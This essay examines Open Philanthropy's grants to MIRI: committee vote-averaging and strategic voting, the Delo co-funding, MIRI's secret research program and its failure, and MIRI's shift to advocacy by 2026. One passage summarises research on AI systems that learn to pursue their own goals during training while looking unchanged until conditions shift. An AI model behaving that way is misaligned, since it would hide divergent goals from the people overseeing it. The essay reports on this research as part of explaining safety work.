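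Before this, a single program officer had recommended the amount. Open Philanthropy said it tried a committee because it had struggled to decide how large a grant each organization should get as the organizations grew. It had also struggled to understand their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to hold them to account, "given how much of their funding we're providing". It hoped a committee would make its judgments less idiosyncratic and give each organization more people to answer to.

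The foundation acknowledged that it felt it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would. It also believed that individual donors, particularly donors to these organizations, sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. This matters for the 2018 dispute because readers who approved of the MIRI grant had mostly trusted the people who made it.

MIRI was partly an exception, because Open Philanthropy had examined its research at length in 2016. But that review covered papers and results from 2015 and 2016, and by 2019 MIRI was keeping most of its newer work private. A donor who gave in 2019 because Open Philanthropy had vetted MIRI's research was therefore relying largely on a review of older work.

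Open Philanthropy's description of the committee and its writeups of the MIRI grants do not name the committee's members or give their votes. This made the foundation less accountable to its readers, though the committee may have improved its oversight of MIRI. When Beckstead was the investigator, anyone could look up what he had written about MIRI and where he had worked. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that the case for a grant could become hard to separate from friendships. Advisers who knew these organizations well probably knew some of the people who ran them, but readers could not check whether they did.

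### What averaging does

Suppose five members each vote on how to divide a $10 million budget, and their votes for MIRI are $0, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The mean is $2 million, and the median, or middle vote, is $1 million.

The mean and the median differ because one member voted for $6 million. If that member had voted for $1 million instead, the mean would have been $1 million, so that vote doubled the grant. The median would have been $1 million either way.

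Averaging in effect gives each of the five members control of a fifth of the budget, or $2 million. The enthusiast, who wants 60% of the budget to go to MIRI, gives it 60% of that share, or $1.2 million. The others give $0, $0.2 million, $0.2 million and $0.4 million, which brings MIRI's total to $2 million.

Other ways of deciding would have given MIRI less. If the committee had needed everyone's consent, the member who voted for nothing could have blocked the grant. If it had decided by majority, MIRI would have received $1 million, because four members would have supported at least that much but only two would have supported $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose to average the votes to leave room for individual judgment and preserve its hits-based philosophy. Averaging still gives some money to a long shot that one member strongly favors and the other four reject, which a majority vote would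 not fund.

The average is much less than the enthusiast wanted, however. MIRI might have received $6 million if the enthusiast had been the program officer, and nothing if the strongest skeptic had been. Choosing one of the five at random to decide would also give MIRI $2 million on average, but the actual grant would depend heavily on luck. The committee removed most of that luck. Averaging has a drawback for a funder that wants extraordinary successes, because some projects need a minimum amount of money to work at all. If MIRI needed $6 million to hire a team large enough to make progress, $2 million might achieve very little. Karnofsky originally advised letting very few people make each decision, and a committee that averages is a compromise between that advice and the foundation's wish for more scrutiny.

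An average also does not show how much the members disagreed, since five votes of $2 million would produce the same grant as the votes in the example. A larger grant could mean that every member had become slightly more favorable, that one had become much more favorable while the others had not changed, or that the committee had more money to divide. Without the votes, outsiders could not tell from the size of a grant what the committee thought of MIRI.

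### The incentive to exaggerate

Members can also gain by voting for something other than what they want. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) studied ways of combining people's proposals for dividing a budget, such as a city's spending on health, schools and parks. It rejected averaging the proposals because voters can easily manipulate the result. A voter who wants a 60/40 split between two projects may propose 100/0 if the first project has little support, because this pulls the average closer to 60/40.

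The same thing can happen in the example. The enthusiast thinks MIRI should get $6 million, but an honest vote leads to a grant of only $2 million. Voting for the full $10 million raises the grant to $2.8 million. The member who wanted $2 million now thinks MIRI is getting too much, and can bring the grant down to $2.4 million by voting for nothing. If the two members who wanted $1 million do the same, the grant returns to $2 million, but four of the five votes no longer reflect what the members think.

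Exaggeration doesn't always cancel out like this, and for an unpopular project it tends to favor the enthusiast. Suppose four members want MIRI to get nothing and one wants it to get $6 million. If all five vote honestly, the average is $1.2 million. If the enthusiast votes for $10 million instead, the average rises to $2 million, and the other four can't offset this because they can't vote for less than zero.

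Using the median would remove this incentive in the example, since the middle vote stays at $1 million whether the enthusiast votes for $6 million or $10 million. But the medians may not add up to the budget. If three members each vote to give all $10 million to a different grantee, every grantee receives votes of $10 million, $0 and $0, so each median is $0 and the committee would spend nothing.

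One solution is to choose the division closest overall to the members' proposals. Freeman and colleagues credit earlier researchers with showing that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, but the rule strongly favors majorities. If 100 voters want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, the first project gets everything, which a hits-based funder would not want.

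Freeman and colleagues found a rule that resists manipulation and protects minorities. It adds invented votes, called phantoms, to the real ones and takes the median. If the choice is between MIRI and everything else, a committee of five has six phantoms, spaced evenly at $0, $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million. With the five real votes, that makes 11 numbers, and the middle one is $2 million. This equals the average of the honest votes, but the enthusiast gains nothing by voting for $10 million, because the middle number remains $2 million.

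With more than two options, the phantoms move upward together until the medians add up to the whole budget. If each member gives the whole budget to one grantee, each grantee gets a share of the budget equal to the share of members who chose it. The guarantee against manipulation assumes that members care only about how far the result is from their preferred division, counting every dollar of difference equally. The rule sometimes chooses a division when another would please at least one member more and no member less.

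The method relied on the restraint of Open Philanthropy's committee members, though none of this shows that any of them exaggerated. They were a small group who discussed the grants before voting, and if they could see each other's votes, a member who gave the entire budget to MIRI would have had to explain that choice to the others. They may also have cared more about making good grants than about getting their way.

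### The 2019 grant

MIRI was among the grantees in the committee's first round. In February 2019 it received a two-year grant, which it announced as $2,112,500. The three-year grant from 2017 still had one payment of $1.25 million to come, so the two grants together were to give MIRI about $2.31 million that year. MIRI said that Open Philanthropy had not decided how much to give in 2020 beyond the roughly $1.06 million left from the new grant, and that Open Philanthropy planned to use the committee for any future grants.

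Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to the grant in November 2019, bringing it to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The foundation did not give a purpose for the addition, and MIRI did not mention it in its fundraising appeal at the end of that year. The extra money does not seem to have been part of the 2020 payment, because in April 2020 MIRI still put the second half of the grant at about $1.06 million, half of the original amount.

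MIRI's budget may explain the extra $540,000. MIRI spent around $6 million in 2019, more than the $4.4–5.5 million it had forecast a year earlier. The $2.31 million it expected from Open Philanthropy was about 38% of what it spent. If the foundation paid the extra $540,000 in 2019, its share rose to about 47%, close to the half it had aimed for since 2017. However, neither organization gave this as the reason.

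In the writeup, Open Philanthropy said little about why MIRI should get more. MIRI planned to spend the money on alignment research, a summer program for research fellows, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past writeups, both of which had expressed doubts about the value of MIRI's research. It said that the final figure came from the committee's combined judgments. Taken literally, the writeup implies that Open Philanthropy still had most of its doubts when it raised its support in 2019.

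### The 2020 grant and Ben Delo

The 2020 grant, $7,703,750 over two years, was MIRI's largest. Open Philanthropy dated it to February 2020, and MIRI announced it in April. The writeup has four sentences, apart from a note on who had reviewed it. In them, Open Philanthropy stated the amount, described MIRI's plans in general terms, mentioned the 2019 grant, and repeated that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the figure. It did not mention logical induction, newer research or any change in its advisers' opinions.

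Part of the money was to come from a new donor. In November, Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would let Open Philanthropy allocate some of his giving. He would start by giving about $5 million a year to work meant to improve humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. According to MIRI, about $1.46 million of its grant was to come through this partnership and about $6.24 million from Open Philanthropy's main funders.

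In an update to the announcement, Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy had dropped the plan after legal charges against Delo and had never received any funding from him. By then the foundation had told a few grantees that the partnership was paying for part of their grants. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna covered these amounts, so MIRI still received the full $7,703,750. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750, which excludes Delo's share.

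Open Philanthropy also reported higher figures than Good Ventures for two other grants from early 2020. For the grant to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, Open Philanthropy reported $3,457,284, while Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists $2,893,125. For the grant to Ought, which studied how to break hard reasoning tasks into small pieces, Open Philanthropy reported $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333. Both were probably among the grants that Delo was expected to help fund.

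In both cases the missing amount is 19.5% of what Good Ventures lists, while for MIRI it is 23.4%. The two matching figures suggest that the foundation may have set the main funders' contributions first and then added a supplement from Delo. If so, MIRI might have received about $6.2 million had Open Philanthropy never planned the partnership, and nearly a fifth of its largest grant resulted from a donation that never happened. The foundation has not said how it divided the expected money, so this is a guess.

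### What MIRI received each year

The table shows the four general support grants and when Open Philanthropy paid them, or was due to, in millions of dollars.

| Grant | Amount awarded | 2016–2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 0.50 | | | |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | | | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | | | | 7.70 |
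| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | **1.75** | **1.25** | **2.31** | **8.76** |

The yearly columns leave out the $540,000 added in November 2019, because neither organization said when the foundation paid it. The last column comes to about $4.38 million a year. The payments also do not match MIRI's spending exactly. For example, Open Philanthropy based the 2017 grant on MIRI's expected spending from 2018 to 2020 but paid the first installment in 2017.

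Open Philanthropy also made grants to or through MIRI that were not general support. One, for $150,000, funded a retraining project and counted toward the $1.4 million that MIRI received in 2018. According to Open Philanthropy, the project would pay stipends to programmers and other technically skilled people while they spent three to six months moving into AI safety. Claire Zabel, a member of the foundation's staff, investigated that grant. Another grant, for $100,000 over two years, passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy described it as a renewal of support from December 2016, and Daniel Dewey investigated it. MIRI could not spend that money on its own research, so it does not belong in the total.

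MIRI's yearly income from Open Philanthropy rose by about 90%, from $2.31 million to $4.38 million. The 2020 grant was nearly three times as large as the 2019 grant, but comparing the two overstates the growth in support because the 2019 grant supplemented an earlier one that was still paying out.

MIRI's own growth accounts for much of the increase since 2017. That year, Open Philanthropy agreed to pay about half of MIRI's budget, based on an estimate of about $2.5 million a year. By the end of 2019, MIRI expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, mostly on salaries. Its research team was about to reach 20, and it hoped to add around ten more people by the end of 2021. MIRI estimated that Open Philanthropy's support would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies an average budget of about $7.3 million a year.

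If Open Philanthropy had only kept paying half, its support would have risen from $1.25 million a year to $3.65 million, half of $7.3 million. That rise accounts for $2.40 million of the $3.13 million increase, or about three-quarters. The rest came from paying a larger share.

Even so, Open Philanthropy could have kept paying $1.25 million a year and let other donors decide whether MIRI should expand. In 2016 it had declined to pay for faster growth. It recorded then that MIRI wanted to put any money beyond a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety. Four years later, Open Philanthropy's support alone was larger than that budget. If a funder pays half of a grantee's budget without judging whether the grantee should grow, the grantee's ambitions can determine the size of the grant.

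### Passing one half

Neither organization explained why Open Philanthropy exceeded its usual limit of half of MIRI's budget, but Delo's expected contribution may be the reason. Open Philanthropy was due to pay $8.76 million over 2020 and 2021. If that was 60% of MIRI's budgets, the budgets totaled $14.6 million. Subtracting Delo's $1.46 million leaves $7.3 million, exactly half. On this reading, Moskovitz and Tuna were meant to pay half and Delo, as a separate donor, another 10%, but they exceeded the limit because they covered Delo's part.

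The match could be a coincidence, since MIRI's 60% was a rough figure. If the true figure was 55%, the main funders' planned share was about 46%, and if it was 65%, about 54%. Open Philanthropy had also gone above half for other grantees, so it may have made another exception. The committee voted on amounts of money, so its average could also have passed half of MIRI's budget without anyone intending it.

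Whatever the reason, the larger share made MIRI more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had set up the committee partly because it was providing so much of its grantees' funding without enough oversight. MIRI still needed about $2.9 million a year from other funders. It had expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in early 2020, the same amount as the year before, but received $300,000. It also received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

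### The committee's other grantees

Open Philanthropy's short writeups on MIRI were not unusual. Open Philanthropy used almost the same sentence about unchanged pros and cons for 80,000 Hours and Ought. The sentence also appears in the 2020 writeup of two grants, totaling $4,146,795, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. It was evidently standard text for the committee's grants, so it is weak evidence that anyone had freshly compared the arguments for and against MIRI and found them unchanged.

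The amounts are more informative, and the table compares MIRI's with those of the two other large grantees. The 2019 figures come from Open Philanthropy's grants database. The figure for the Centre for Effective Altruism includes another $1,755,921 from Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*.

| Grantee | Awarded in 2019 | Awarded in early 2020 |
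|---|---:|---:|
| 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | $3,457,284 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $4,512,171 | $4,146,795 |
| MIRI | $2,652,500 | $7,703,750 |

MIRI's share of these awards rose from about 22% to about 50%, while the other two recipients both received less. This suggests that the committee moved money toward MIRI, since a larger budget alone would probably have raised all three awards. The evidence is limited, because the grants may cover different lengths of time and MIRI was still receiving money from its 2017 grant in 2019. When that grant ended, the committee would have had to add $1.25 million a year just to keep MIRI's total support the same.

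Another grantee received a similar increase a year later. *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* reports awards of $7.5 million, up from about $4.1 million, and again states that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before. The committee's public writeups generally gave no reason for large increases, so MIRI's was not unusual. But MIRI was the grantee whose core work Open Philanthropy had publicly doubted at length, so readers had more reason to want an explanation in its case.

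### The reassessment foreseen in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, which would have been around August 2018. It published no such reassessment. When it announced the 2019 and 2020 grants, it did not say that MIRI had met any of the conditions Open Philanthropy had set for renewal at the two-year point.

The foundation's annual reviews show that it published little evaluation of its past grants in those years. It had planned internal reviews of each major focus area for 2018, covering impact and lessons learned. The following spring, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that reviews were finished only for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, not for AI risk, and neither had a public summary.

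A year later the foundation had completed one major case study of its impact and was drafting several smaller ones. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that these were internal, and that many were unsuitable for publication because they drew on frank conversations with grantees and others. He listed the continued support for MIRI among the year's highlights in AI risk but did not assess its results. In the next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, he did not list MIRI's largest grant among the highlights. By then the foundation had paused its impact evaluation work because of staff changes and a decision to focus on finding new causes to fund.

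The committee's discussions may have served as a reassessment. Its members read what MIRI submitted and considered how much more money it could use, and they may have known far more about its private research than outsiders did. But in 2016 the foundation had consulted academics and technical advisers, and had published reviews of three papers along with its own conclusions. Nothing comparable accompanied the two later grants, although they totaled more than $10 million.

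Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022. Two Open Philanthropy staff teams took over the committee's work, one focused on building the field of global catastrophic risks and the other on effective altruism in global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy had introduced the committee as an experiment, but it did not say how the experiment had turned out in its short notice of the closure.

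## The research the grants paid for, and what followed up to 2026

In 2017, the year of the $3.75 million grant, MIRI started a research program that needed programmers as well as mathematicians. By July, four full-time researchers had joined and two had left, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In December, MIRI (2017) announced that it hoped to hire about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It had previously planned to level off at 13 to 17 researchers but now expected to exceed that. In *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares (2018) explained that MIRI had known how to speed up its older research only by finding an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work.

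MIRI nearly met its target: by the end of 2019 it had eight more research staff than two years earlier, and a ninth was about to start. Most new hires came through four-and-a-half-day workshops, where MIRI paid the expenses of programmers who wanted to learn about AI risk. The eight workshops in 2018 led to one full-time hire, four internships and about ten other promising candidates, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019). Several other participants joined different safety organizations.

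### Who paid for the growth

The table compares what MIRI spent with what Open Philanthropy paid it in general support, in millions of dollars. The table again leaves out the $540,000 added to the 2019 grant.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Open Philanthropy's general support |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| 2018 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 2019 | about 6 | 2.31 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 4.38 |

Over the four years, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of what MIRI spent. The grants were for general support, so nobody can match them to particular projects.

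MIRI's first burst of growth owed more to other donors than to Open Philanthropy. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, 42% of it in cryptocurrency, which many supporters gave while prices were near a peak. As a result, it spent $3.75 million in 2018 instead of the planned $2.8 million. According to MIRI (2018), the extra money paid for more workshops, a bigger internship program, better salaries for staff who had been earning little, and more choice of office space. Nine interns cost about $170,000, and the new office about $300,000 more than MIRI had budgeted.

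Another donor, the Long-Term Future Fund, was closely connected with Open Philanthropy. In 2018 Nick Beckstead, who was stepping down as the fund's manager, recommended that it give MIRI $489,000. MIRI's *Summer MIRI Updates* (2018) describes the money as mainly for making the organization more efficient and its staff more productive.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for retraining stipends. MIRI took no formal applications, and a staff member, Buck Shlegeris, chose the candidates. Two people received a total of $54,000 in 2018. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. At $27,000 a person, the whole grant would have paid for five or six people. The grant was an inexpensive experiment in the kind of field-building that Daniel Dewey had found lacking in MIRI's main research.

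### The private program

Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent. A programmer chooses how to measure a neural network's errors, and a computer then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside the network to reduce those errors. The finished network may work very well, but nobody designed or fully understands its inner workings. MIRI thought that an advanced system built this way would be too opaque to align.

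The most ambitious part of the new program was a search for an alternative to gradient descent. Soares wanted a method of building AI that would be as widely applicable but would produce systems that people could understand and direct, even if it was slower and less efficient. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to use software to test some alignment problems that researchers had previously studied only on paper. Its staff wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell. MIRI published almost nothing more specific than this.

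Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to such puzzles, but a student can now learn one because later mathematicians found clearer concepts. Soares thought people were about as confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal as those mathematicians were about infinity.

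The new work was more practical than agent foundations because it involved writing programs, but the case for its relevance was much the same. Soares warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new research either. He also admitted that, for now, outsiders would have to judge its value mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. A practical use on a current AI system would have done most to persuade Dewey, and Soares was not offering anything like that soon.

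The favorable review behind the 2017 grant also had little bearing on the program, because the reviewer had assessed logical induction. The review was some evidence that MIRI's researchers were capable, but within a year or two many of the people MIRI was hiring were engineers working on something else.

### Nondisclosed by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be nondisclosed by default. New results would stay internal unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

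One reason was that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that contains it, so adding a number between 1.9 and 2.1 to one between 2.9 and 3.1 gives a result between 4.8 and 5.2. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory cannot recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it helped researchers invent the machine learning systems that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and it might take years to find out.

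Soares also thought the policy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding whole areas because an idea there might be dangerous to share. They reported that ideas came more freely at closed retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He wrote that logical induction had no practical use for machine learning researchers and was not meant to. He compared MIRI's work so far to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which had been of limited use to other scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas in them into a few equations.

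The arguments about danger and usefulness conflict slightly, because research that outsiders cannot yet use is less likely to help them build dangerous systems. Soares could reply that an idea useless today may matter in ten years. That is true, but it would justify keeping almost any basic research secret.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less criticism from other scientists and find it harder to recruit, and prospective donors would have more trouble telling whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept them partly because it was less short of money than before. Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest regular funder, so its grants probably made the secrecy easier to maintain.

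In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked for a case for MIRI's research that was stronger and easier to evaluate. The new policy made the case for the private program harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy could still have had someone review the private work in confidence, as two people had done for it with logical induction before MIRI wrote that up. It has not said whether it did.

Anyone without that access had to rely on MIRI's reputation, public papers and progress reports. The public papers were a poor guide, since MIRI warned that they were not representative of its research as a whole. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, accordingly described MIRI through its agent foundations work, the part donors could read.

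Even announced results could be hard to check. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, which is about how an AI system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and six months later MIRI still described it as forthcoming.

### What MIRI published

The best-known agent foundations work of the period was *Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Its contribution was to present MIRI's scattered problems as consequences of a single fact, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. It contains few new theorems. A real agent cannot treat the world as separate from itself, as a chess program can treat the board, because the world contains the agent, is too large for it to model completely, and may contain copies of it. The agent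 may also build successors or have parts that work against one another.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* followed in 2019. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. It concerns AI systems that learn to pursue goals of their own during training. In a rough parallel, natural selection favored people who passed on their genes but produced people who want other things and use birth control. Training might likewise reward a network for one thing and produce one that pursues another, with no visible difference until conditions change. This was the public work most clearly relevant to deep learning, and MIRI was very pleased with the research it prompted elsewhere.

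Most of the other results were narrower:

- Sam Eisenstat showed that a reasoner using ordinary probability theory can avoid one of the problems that had led MIRI to develop logical induction. He also solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about logic.
- *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* extended MIRI's work on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, by making the reading cost something.
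- *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* sorted the ways in which a measure can stop being a good guide once people or machines aim at it.
- *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Ben Levinstein, defended MIRI's approach to decision theory. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the leading journals in the subject, accepted it in 2019.
- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings.
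- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, also from 2020, is a theory of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

The paper's acceptance by a philosophy journal partly addresses the 2018 complaint that MIRI published too little peer-reviewed work. It is also consistent with Dewey's opinion that MIRI's decision theory was an advance in philosophy, but that its value for AI safety was much less clear.

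MIRI graded some of this work itself. In early 2018 Garrabrant predicted how much progress its public research would make that year in each area of agent foundations, and a year later he scored the actual progress. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak to modest, and 3 means modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Modeling a world that contains the agent | 3 | 1 |
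| Delegating safely to other agents | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts aligned | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five scores fell short of the prediction and the other two matched it. MIRI cautioned that the scores understate what it achieved, because it kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected. That is fair, but the same secrecy led MIRI to stop making such predictions for 2019, so donors lost one of the few measures they had.

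### "Largely failed"

MIRI grew gloomier about the private program with each report. In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 Soares still felt less confused each week, but he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, though he expected some reasonably soon. Two months later Open Philanthropy awarded the $7.7 million grant.

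In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that progress was slow, which was nearly as bad as no progress if advanced AI might arrive before the program was finished. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began looking for new ideas. MIRI was just as pessimistic about most other people's plans for alignment, so it did not simply join their efforts.

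This judgment applied only to the program begun in 2017. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling back only that program, and it continued its work on agent foundations.

The failure is weak evidence about whether Open Philanthropy was right to pay for the program, because under hits-based giving even a good long shot usually fails. Suppose a funder thinks a project is equally likely to have a 10% chance of success, which would make it an excellent bet, or a 0.1% chance, which would perhaps make it a poor one. The project would fail 90% of the time in the first case and 99.9% of the time in the second. If it fails, the funder's credence that it was an excellent bet should drop only from 50% to about 47%.

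By the same reasoning, the idea of hits-based giving can't show that the grants were justified, because a funder could call any failed project a reasonable long shot, and the claim would be equally hard to refute.

The cause of the failure would be more informative. If the theory was wrong, the advisers who doubted MIRI's approach were probably right. If MIRI managed the work badly, the idea might still be promising and the mistake was in choosing the team. If the problem was too hard, that is an outcome a funder of long shots should expect fairly often. Soares couldn't choose among these explanations, and outsiders had even less evidence because the technical details were private.

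That secrecy also weakened one of the best arguments for funding MIRI. Dewey had wanted the foundation to support some work on highly reliable agent design partly to find out whether it could help. Other researchers may avoid repeating a failure if they can study it, but MIRI kept its failed work private, so they learned mainly that two people who had believed in the approach no longer did.

Giving the money as general support worked better, because Soares could abandon the program without losing the funding. A grant tied to the program would have given him a reason to continue it, or to describe it more hopefully than he did.

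A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, defended MIRI's research record in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He thought agent foundations had been a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He said a research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing, but he still considered it "absolutely the right bet". His dates are later than those of the program Soares gave up on, so he may have misremembered or meant a successor to it. He also said that MIRI's staff seem to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of success. MIRI has published few such estimates. Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018, a small and imperfect sample, were too optimistic.

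### From research to public warning

Open Philanthropy seems to have made no grant to MIRI after 2020. In July 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on MIRI listed the foundation's total as over $14.7 million. The four general support grants and the retraining grant add up to $14.76 million, so there had been no other large grant by then, and MIRI has not announced one since.

The foundation does not appear to have explained publicly why the grants stopped. One possible reason is that by the end of 2021, when the last grant ran out, MIRI had abandoned the program it had been most excited about and had no settled plan to replace it. Another is that Open Philanthropy closed its committee in early 2022. MIRI may also have had no need to ask for another grant, since MIRI (2025) recalled that support in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser.

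MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and around then technical research stopped being its main work. It adopted a new strategy in 2023, which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the following January in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction, but the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and would explain its views to a wide audience. Research would continue but would probably matter less than either.

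Many readers welcomed the change, but one thought it would do harm because MIRI would probably discourage people from technical research without influencing politics. The change reversed the position Soares had taken in 2018, when he wrote that MIRI should leave outreach to others and take a "straight shot" at the research.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By then MIRI had about seven people working on communications and another team drafting proposals for how governments could stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. For 2026 it expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, most of it on policy. Tech Times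 UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reported in October that Soares, now MIRI's president, was calling for limits on advanced AI.

MIRI paid for this transition largely from savings. At the end of 2024 it had just over two years of reserves and dropped a planned fundraiser, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, lists a loss of $4.97 million for that year and net assets of $15.24 million. A year later MIRI expected to have about $10 million left and asked donors for $6 million. It wasn't sure that donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund campaigning.

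In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought the total to $3.4 million. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser and these two gifts together roughly tripled the organization's reserves.

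Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. MIRI named only Moskovitz as the donor and did not mention the foundation or his reasons for giving. The gift shows that one of the original funders thought MIRI worth supporting in 2026, but it is weak evidence of what he thought of the earlier research, because MIRI now does different work.

### Deep learning ten years later

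Open Philanthropy's technical advisers agreed in 2016 that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016. AI is not yet transformative, in the sense of changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but the most capable systems of late 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and they already do a great deal of skilled work.

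This should lower anyone's estimate of how useful agent foundations will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research has a 2% chance of helping if deep learning produces transformative AI by 2036 and a 20% chance otherwise. If a funder raised the probability of the deep learning scenario from 50% to 90%, their estimate of the overall chance of helping would fall from 11% (0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.20) to 3.8% (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.20). Dewey's estimate would probably fall for the same reason.

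The private program was at least as vulnerable, because a replacement for gradient descent is useful only if someone has time to develop it and the leading AI companies are willing to adopt it. In 2018, Soares had made a point similar to the advisers'. He wrote that if deep learning was already close to producing AI as capable as people, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. MIRI was not focusing on those systems at the time.

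*Risks from Learned Optimization* is the clearest exception. The danger it describes arises because people train neural networks instead of designing them, so the success of deep learning made the paper more relevant. The paper was a small part of MIRI's work, though, and three of its five authors were outside collaborators.

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one critic quoted a review in *Asterisk* by Clara Collier, who objected that Yudkowsky's argument for catastrophe had hardly changed although the technology was completely different from what he had imagined in 2008. Collier pointed out that current systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking, which might make them safer. The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people built AI. He said that any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to align, and that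 deep learning made matters worse because nobody understands what happens inside the networks.

That reply may defend MIRI's warnings well, but it does not help the case for the research that Open Philanthropy funded. Although a warning can apply to every kind of advanced AI, research meant to help people build a safe system has to suit the kind they build. MIRI no longer expects such research, its own or anyone else's, to be ready in time.
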